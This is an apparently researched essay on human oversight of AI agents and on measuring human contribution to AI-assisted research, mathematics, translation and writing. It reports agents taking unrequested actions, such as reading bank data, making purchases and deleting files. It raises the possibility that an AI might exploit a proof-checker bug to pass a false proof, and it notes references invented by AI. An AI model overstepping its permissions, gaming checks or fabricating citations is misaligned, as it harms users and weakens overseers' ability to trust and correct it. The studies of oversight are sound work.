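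Another approach is to judge a command by its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the approver a short report of what changed. In one case, the user had asked for a database update that also deleted three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Approval took about three seconds and cost roughly two cents per task. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be tried in an isolated copy, but the method could help human approvers as well as classifiers.

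### Plans, single actions and standing rules

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This contrast suggests that people engage more with questions about what to build than with questions about whether a particular command may run. They are also better placed to judge what to build, since only they know what they want. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it would cause harm.

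Approving a plan leaves its execution unchecked, and an agent with a sensible plan to tidy up a project can still delete the wrong folder. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Plan approval therefore works best when something else checks the commands. Claude Code offers this combination through one of its plan approval options, which also switches the session to auto mode.

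People can also step in at points other than the plan. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Checks partway through a task can save time too, because a mistake is easier to fix before the agent builds on it. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

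Similar choices arise with computer-use agents, which operate websites and other software for a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three tiers of oversight in OpenAI's Operator. The agent asks the user for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

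*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements for overseeing an agent on everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

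| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person first writes four standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Referring a doubtful action to a person offers no protection if the person approves it. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem because a blocked agent usually tries another approach before anyone sees a prompt.

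The standing rules did worst, although people might expect to decide better in advance than mid-task. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule, while 133 ran because somebody approved them at the time. People in all three groups still felt about equally in control.

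These results need some caution because the day was a script with no real money or messages, and because Yan recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random. That group's deficit compared with the model's group was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Unrequested actions aren't always harmful, either. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 35% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

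Watching an agent can also change what people notice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants do eight tasks on their own and eight while overseeing Operator, on web pages designed to manipulate users. While overseeing, participants narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path, which may lead people to miss a cheaper option or a pre-ticked box elsewhere on the page.

### Reviewing the finished code

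Even if nobody approves individual commands, a person often reviews the finished code before it is added to a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether that review weakens as reviewers gain experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

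The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second half of each person's reviews. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

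The rise doesn't seem to reflect a general loosening of standards. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' code rose. The agents weren't submitting smaller changes, either. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern fits habituation better than a reasonable growth in trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more should still have inspected the code as closely as before.

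That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Reviewers write comments mainly when they find something to discuss, so better code would produce fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time. They did find that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts somewhat against the idea that the agents simply improved. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which agents and tasks are reliable. Counting the bugs that people later found in approved code would help settle the question.

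Reviewers in this study still approved far less readily than users who respond to permission prompts, and in most reviews they commented or requested changes. A pull request gives them a complete piece of work to judge, often with test results, and they can usually take a few hours over it. However, if auto mode leads developers to submit 25% more pull requests, these reviewers will have to do some of the checking that it removes from individual commands.

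### Does agent design weaken the overseer?

Anthropic responds to inattentive approvers by asking for their approval less often. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the agents' design is partly responsible. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow fast-moving technical detail and judge the safety of each step, through an interface that shows what the agent is doing but not what an overseer needs to know. Mitchell and her colleagues also argue that, with long use, people lose the skills and critical habits that checking requires.

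They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries, even if no developer intends it. Those summaries then make the next plan easier to approve without thought. This is a reasonable concern about any system that learns from approvals, but Mitchell and her co-authors present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

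Their remedies would change both the software and the job:

- **Before a decision**, users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- **During the work**, the agent finishes a logical unit and presents all the changes together. Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- **Across a working day**, organisations plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and use the misses to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.
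- **Over months**, people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers also drop targets that reward quick approval, and don't assign oversight to someone who benefits when the output passes.

Some of these measures would be impractical for single commands. A 30-second question before each of 100 commands would take 50 minutes of a developer's day, while the same question before three plans would take a minute and a half. The tester experiment also suggests that rest would help only so much, since people missed most dangerous commands even near the start. Planted errors look more promising, but Mitchell and her co-authors warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees instead of to improve oversight.

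They anticipate the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, and reply that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers one. Developers' own accounts support the first point. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, several software practitioners reported skipping the agent's displayed reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Still, 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step.

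Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and her co-authors respond that people evaluate a search engine's results after it returns them, but have to authorise an agent's actions while it is still working. They add that agents are changing too fast for users' habits to catch up. The first point is stronger, because the second also applies to their own remedies, which researchers would have to test on agents that may soon be out of date.

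The two positions overlap, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends automated checks for things that don't require judgement, and auto mode is a large step in that direction. They differ over what developers do with the time saved. If developers read plans and finished code more carefully, auto mode could improve human oversight in some ways while reducing it in others, but if they run five agents at once, they will know less about each one. Anthropic's figures on productivity and blocked commands don't distinguish between these outcomes. A company could find out by planting errors in plans and pull requests before and after it adopts auto mode, and comparing the share that developers catch.

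People also need some sign that their checking matters. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community. But no interface change removed their doubt about the feedback, which had little chance to have an effect because the lecturer used it to update the assistant only once during the study. A developer who rejects a coding agent's plan, by contrast, sees a new one within minutes.

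## AI-led research: human contribution measured in percentages

Scientists who let AI agents do much of a study have often kept quiet about it, partly because journals and conferences don't accept AI systems as co-authors. In October 2025 an online conference called Agents4Science did the opposite. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, and the human co-authors had to declare roughly what percentage of the work people had done. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe the conference, which they organised, and its four tiers:

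| Category | Declared contribution |
|---|---|
| A | At least 95% human |
| B | 50–95% human |
| C | 50–95% AI |
| D | At least 95% AI |

Authors chose a category for each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. Someone who thought of the question and left the rest to an agent might declare A, C, D and D.

The categories don't specify how to measure contribution. If a biologist types a 20-word idea and an agent expands it into a 500-word hypothesis, the stage belongs in Category D by word count, although the biologist may have made the only decision that mattered.

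Agents4Science also required the agent to do the core work of coding, making figures and writing, though people could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback. It excluded research done mainly by people and papers that relied heavily on human laboratory work. The results therefore can't show how AI-led research compares with ordinary research, and authors whose papers barely qualified had a reason to overstate the AI's share of the work.

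### Which papers got in

The conference received 253 complete submissions. Three AI reviewers scored each one from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers (31%) with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who couldn't see the AI reviews. The organisers rejected the other 174 based on the AI reviewers' scores and accepted 48 of the 79. Papers went through the same process whatever their declared category, from those made almost entirely by AI to those largely designed by a person.

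Bianchi and colleagues report that papers in Category D at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Papers in Category C or D at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of acceptances (55.3%). Together, these percentages give approximate acceptance rates for three groups.

| Declared AI share | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
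| At least 95% at every stage | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| At least half at every stage, but under 95% at one or more | 84 | 19 | 23% |
| Under half at one or more stages | 110 | 21 | 19% |

(The accepted papers add up to 47 because the published percentages fit that total better than 48.)

The conference accepted about 12% of the fully AI papers, compared with 21% of all the others. Bianchi and colleagues take the difference as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. But the group with the largest human share did slightly worse than the middle group, which would be unexpected if quality rose steadily with the human share. The numbers are also small. At the overall acceptance rate of 19%, the conference would have accepted 11 of the fully AI papers instead of seven, and a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

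Even a larger gap wouldn't show that human input caused the higher quality. Authors reported their own shares, which nobody checked, and they put in different amounts of effort. Someone who spends an afternoon having an agent write a paper will probably declare Category D throughout, as will someone who has an agent write ten papers and submits the best one. The second person is likely to do better, even without editing anything. Choosing the best paper is a form of human input, but it is easy to leave out of a percentage.

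The first round of review is also a problem because the AI reviewers disagreed a lot. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 2.73 points, on a scale with a range of five points. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the researchers had reported only their favourable results. If the AI reviewers preferred the style of papers that people had edited, for example, that alone could have produced the gap. Bianchi and colleagues didn't report the categories of the 79 papers that passed the first round, but the submissions, checklists and reviews are public, so somebody could work out whether the gap arose at the AI stage or the human one.

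An automated check of references found problems that a declared percentage of human contribution would not reveal. Only about 44% of submissions had no suspect references. The rest had at least one that a web search couldn't match, in many cases probably because the AI had invented it. Many of the human co-authors evidently put their names to these papers without checking that the references existed, which takes about a minute per reference.

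### Levels based on roles

More recent scales for AI in research describe who does what instead of using percentages. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, defines five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1. Consultant | Answers questions | Asks, and evaluates the answers |
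| 2. Typist | Writes code or text, but doesn't run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
| 3. Collaborator | Carries out a task, runs the code and fixes problems | Reviews each result and assigns the next task |
| 4. Research associate | Follows a research plan for hours or days | Steers and audits |

At level 3 the agent stops after each task, which makes the researcher a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. At level 4 the researcher becomes a switch: the agent starts the next experiment by itself, while the researcher reads its report from time to time and can redirect the agent. "50–95% AI" could describe either arrangement.

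A researcher's role doesn't measure their effort, though. Zimmer and colleagues' longest session ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention, but they accept that a high degree of certainty about the results still requires rigorous review by the researcher, which they call "a feature, not a bug". A researcher at level 4 could easily spend more time checking results than one at level 2 spends on the whole project.

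*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, centres its five-level scale on verification. A system stays at level 2 as long as people routinely have to check its work before it counts, however many steps it completes alone. The survey therefore puts The AI Scientist, which turns an idea into a finished manuscript, at the same level as a coding assistant. This seems right, because a system that produces a paper nobody can yet rely on has automated the writing of a paper, which is only part of research.

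Both scales allow for different levels within one project, and a Chinese team found such differences in its own work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how the team developed a small language model with the help of many agents. Nine of the main contributors rated how independently the agents had worked. The ratings were higher for running experiments, monitoring and deploying the model than for designing its architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement. A single average would have hidden this difference, although the ratings are the contributors' impressions of their own project and shouldn't carry much weight.

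The division had been similar at Agents4Science, where people contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Several authors complained that the models of 2025 couldn't come up with novel or complex ideas for experiments. That complaint would be hard to make in the same form after what happened in mathematics a year later.

### The shrinking human part in the Riemann proof

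The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. The answer determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and steered the project to a setting where the real problem resembled the toy one. Claude then increasingly took the lead, and by the end had "far outpaced" Alpöge. For example, the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a length for the chain that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians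 "fall out of their chairs".

No single percentage could describe Alpöge's contribution. Alpöge may have supplied more than half of the original direction, which would be Category A or B at the hypothesis stage. But the proof is 17 million lines of code, and if Alpöge had typed 10,000 of them by hand, the human share of the text would be 0.06%.

People also disagree about how much the human part mattered. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the hundreds of results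 OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

The guidance was probably important, but it is too strong to say the model "could not" have found the proof without it. The main evidence is Alpöge's own account, which covers only what happened with a guide. A proper test would give the same model the problem without help, and would now also have to keep it from seeing the published proof.

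### How a computer checked 17 million lines

The proof's correctness doesn't depend on the size of the human contribution. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Ordinary proofs skip steps that an expert can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof, by contrast, has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow.

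Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a checker called nanoda accepted the entire proof in 28 minutes. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The communities had answered four questions, and only one required human judgement about mathematics.

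| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent programs compared them |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof |

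The last check needed several programs because a kernel can have bugs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, acknowledges in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean's kernel had contained a bug that could have let a false proof through. An AI system under pressure to succeed might find such a bug and exploit it. But different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages, so an exploit that worked on one would probably fail on the others. Two of them also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Human double-checking is rarely this independent. In MASAI, for instance, the second radiologist could see what the first had concluded.

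Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run.

A proof checker catches nearly all invalid steps (*h* is close to 1) and needs very few resources to check each step (*c* is very low). The threshold *c* / (*h* × *L*) is therefore close to zero, so it makes sense to check every step. The checker also gives the AI more freedom. A person approving each step might have vetoed a strange idea about theta lifts, but the checker rejects only steps that don't follow, however unfamiliar the method.

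A large human share doesn't make a proof correct. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI and so with a human share of 100%. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it. The draft was unfinished and came out a year earlier than planned, so the problems don't reflect badly on its author.

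### What people still had to judge

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody has to confirm that the statement is the right one. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had to vet a short definition instead of 17 million lines. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit the argument.

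Lean code doesn't always verify a paper's main result. Buzzard looked at 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the main result, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked it would have been wrong.

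The written proof and the formal one can also differ. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow doesn't match the written argument. If an AI system translates a flawed proof into Lean, it may repair the flaw. The theorem is then true, but people who learn the method from the written version will learn the mistake.

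People also have to understand the proof to use its ideas elsewhere, and understanding has come much more slowly than verification. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University. He trusts the computer, which is "way pickier than I am", but doesn't yet understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. The second draft has 265 pages and still rests on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove.

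This matters because mathematicians were already fairly sure the hypothesis was true. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that they hoped above all for a proof with new ideas they could apply to other problems. McBurnett quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wants the profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing it. If that happens, the human contribution to mathematics may shift from finding proofs to making sense of them.

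Someone also has to take responsibility for the work. Quanta Magazine quotes David Holmes, a mathematician who helped write a declaration on AI and authorship, on the roles that the word "author" has combined, which are having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about it. Different parties can now hold these roles, or nobody may hold them. Hexagon, a new site where mathematicians post papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it that person understands. The second disclosure improves on the Agents4Science form. It is also self-reported, but a seminar audience can check it by asking a few questions.

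### Where such checkers exist

Mathematics is unusually well served by formal verification. Hales lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that already have formal proofs, and Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own papers formalised. Even so, only about 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the 722 because of a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code.

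In software, Lean and similar tools can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but most developers rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Much of machine learning allows a weaker check, in which another researcher reruns the code to see whether it produces the same numbers. This catches invented results but not a badly designed comparison.

*AutoResearch AI* concludes that greater AI autonomy is more credible where a machine can check results quickly, and less credible in laboratory biology, medicine and the social sciences. Experiments in those fields take months, the evidence is mixed and some questions are ethical. No program can confirm that a blood sample came from the right patient or that a survey question meant the same thing to every respondent.

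Most papers in those fields still contain some claims that a machine can check. Suppose an agent writes a study of whether a drug shortens hospital stays. Software can confirm that the references exist, that the code reproduces the tables and that the percentages add up. A person still has to ask whether doctors gave the drug mainly to healthier patients, who would have gone home sooner anyway. Knowing that the paper was 95% AI would do little to help a journal decide what its reviewers should check. The journal would do better to ask for a list of the paper's main claims and who or what had checked each one.

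## Writing, translation and design: human input and creative freedom

People have to judge whether a translated joke is funny or a short story is worth reading, because no program can settle these questions the way it can check a proof. They may also want to contribute for reasons other than catching errors; a writer, for example, usually wants the story to be their own.

"Creative freedom" can mean the person's freedom to shape the work or the system's freedom to produce something unexpected. A novelist who dictates every sentence to an AI system has control but gets no surprises, while one who types only "write me a mystery" leaves room for surprises but has little control. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, cites research that lists "control vs. serendipity" among the tensions that no design can remove. But people can sometimes have both, depending on which part of the work they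 do.

### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

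| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

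People working with AI did better than they would have done alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was stronger would have done alone. Compared with the stronger of the two, the combination did clearly worse on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and slightly better on creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the results came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

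Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally between people and AI than decisions do. A good picture needs an idea, which a person may supply, and a lot of routine detail, which AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task.

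People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust AI with it. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together only 69%.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that generative AI suits collaboration better because people can repeatedly draft, edit and rework with it. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, tested this idea on newer studies, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI with 1,955 results. People working with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (−0.35). The second figure rests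 on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

Generative AI has therefore not removed the average loss. Working alone, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, but AI was clearly better at decisions. If AI becomes better than people at writing and design too, the advantage of creative tasks may disappear. The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

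Averages like these combine speed, accuracy and creative quality into a single measure. Experiments that vary how much humans contribute to one kind of work are more informative about what people gain or lose.

### Translating from scratch or correcting a machine

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, compared three versions of a Kurt Vonnegut story in Catalan and three in Dutch. Professional literary translators wrote one version from scratch and made another by correcting a machine's draft (post-editing). The third was the uncorrected machine draft. Each translator translated one half of the story and post-edited the other, so a reviewer's taste for one person's style couldn't decide the result. Five other literary translators reviewed the versions without knowing how each was made.

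The researchers marked 185 places in the story that call for some creativity, such as puns, idioms and original images. Reviewers counted a "creative shift" wherever the translation departed from the literal wording and still worked. The Dutch machine draft shows what can happen otherwise: it turned the exclamation "Good gravy" into a phrase about nice gravy. The creativity score combines these shifts with errors:

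score = 100 × (creative shifts / 185 − (error points − kudos) / 2,548)

Minor, major and critical errors carry penalties of 1, 5 and 15 points. Reviewers give kudos for exceptionally good solutions. The story is 2,548 words long.

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Score | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 43 | 6.2 hours |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 33 | 5.2 hours |
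| Catalan, machine alone | 15 | 416 | −8 | – |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 41 | 7.5 hours |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 25 | 8.7 hours |
| Dutch, machine alone | 26 | 528 | −7 | – |

(The times leave out nine paragraphs with unreliable records.)

Post-editing cut the translators' typing by about half, but it took the Catalan translators only 16% less time than translating from scratch and took the Dutch translators 16% more. The human share of the work therefore barely changed when measured by time, despite the sharp fall in keystrokes.

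Correcting a machine translation also left more errors than translating from scratch, with about twice as many error points in Catalan and three times as many in Dutch. The Catalan translators removed 84% of the machine draft's error points and the Dutch translators 58%, but the draft had so many that the remainder still exceeded what the same people produced unaided. The draft also drew translators towards literal wording. In Catalan, lost creative shifts account for most of the gap between the corrected and unaided translations, while in Dutch extra errors account for more than a third of it.

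The sample of four translators and one story is small. The Dutch translators had never post-edited before, and reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?* reports partly different results for translation students. They were also more creative when they worked unaided, but they made significantly fewer errors when post-editing. After training, they were more willing to try creative shifts and made more errors. A machine draft may therefore help beginners avoid mistakes that professionals wouldn't make, while limiting the creativity of both groups.

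### Translation with current models

The machine drafts in that experiment came from specialised translation systems that are now several years old. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested much stronger systems. They had AI agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 translate the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels that already had published English translations. The agents drafted, reviewed and revised the text with no human editing.

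Fifteen avid readers each read the human and AI translations of two openings, about 30 pages at a time, and compared them passage by passage. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 passages (68%). When judging whole excerpts, they preferred it by 19 to 11, a difference that could easily be chance. They correctly identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 cases, and they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human.

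The quality of the AI version varied more within a single book than that of the human version. This suggests a tier of oversight in which a human translator reworks only the weak passages, but someone has to find them first. Every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including AI judges, favoured the AI translations overall, so using such a score to choose passages for review could pick the wrong ones.

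*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) uses lines from Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote decades later. A blogger had polled hundreds of readers about their favourites, and the study took the 71 most popular lines from five films. An AI model drafted a short explanation of what made each line funny or hard to translate, and a human expert corrected or approved it. The experts also approved a reference translation for each line. Both tasks together took each expert less than a day per film.

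With the explanations, GPT-6 Sol's versions of these lines came close to the human-approved references on most films. Older models improved only modestly. Models that searched the web found most of the famous lines by themselves, but their own explanations helped them less than the human-approved explanations did.

In one film, a kindly kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a menacing rhyme. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 translated the line accurately but didn't make it rhyme. Given a human explanation of what the line had to achieve, and the freedom to decide how, it produced a couplet that rhymed "so grim and gruff" with "I know my stuff". The reference translation, which a person had approved after several rounds of suggestions from another model, doesn't rhyme, so Claude had found a solution that the experts missed.

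This uses a translator's time very efficiently, but the test conditions favored the method. The researcher who approved the English references also judged the English translations, so a model that followed the explanations was partly matching one person's taste. A new film would also lack fans who have had fifty years to identify its best lines.

### Who has the idea and who writes the words

*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes an advertising experiment by Chen and Chan (2024) that also compared drafting with advising. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements either without AI, with a language model as a "ghostwriter" that drafted the copy, or with the model as a "sounding board" that gave feedback on copy they wrote themselves.

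Non-experts who used AI as a sounding board wrote significantly better advertisements than non-experts without AI, and closed the gap with the experts. The ghostwritten advertisements were the most alike. Chen and Chan also found that ghostwriting made the experts' work worse, apparently because they stayed too close to the model's first draft, much as the literary translators did. A word count would miss the AI's contribution as a sounding board, because the person writes all the copy.

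Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, divided the work more finely. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next, randomly assigning each student to one of three arrangements for the second story. In the first, AI did everything and the student could only accept or reject the result. In the second, the student came up with the idea and the outline, and AI then drafted and edited the story, again subject to the student's approval. In the third, the student and AI worked together from start to finish. Other students and outside raters scored the stories from 1 to 7.

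| Arrangement | Quality, compared with approval only | Similarity between stories |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (first day) | – | 0.647 |
| Student plans, AI writes | +0.34 | 0.710 |
| Student and AI share every stage | +0.32 | 0.743 |
| AI does everything, student approves | – | 0.779 |

Students finished 36% faster on the second day, although some of that may have come from practice. Letting students do the planning improved the stories, and the time saved didn't differ significantly between the arrangements. Drafting time fell by 69% on average, while editing time rose.

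The approval-only stories scored lower mainly on interest and coherence, but raters found them about as original as the others. Under this arrangement, the better writers no longer produced better stories than anyone else.

AI made individual stories more adventurous but the whole collection more uniform. Without AI, many students wrote young adult fiction, often based on their own lives, but with it they all moved in similar directions, towards fantasy, mystery and science fiction. Fifty writers may get the same idea from the model, even if it surprises each of them. This matters little to someone who writes for pleasure, but it matters to a magazine editor who receives all fifty stories. The size of the effect probably won't carry over to newer models, which may be more or less varied than ChatGPT 3.5.

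Students who could only approve also felt less ownership. One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story" and was "far from proud of" the result. Those who planned the story themselves valued keeping their "vision", even though they had little control over the drafting.

People can feel less ownership of their writing without being less satisfied with it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay found their work less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without one did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The students in the story experiment had to follow an assigned arrangement, which may explain why they minded more. An employer who asks staff only whether they are happy with an AI writing tool could miss that they feel their writing is less in their own voice.

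### Grading control in co-creation

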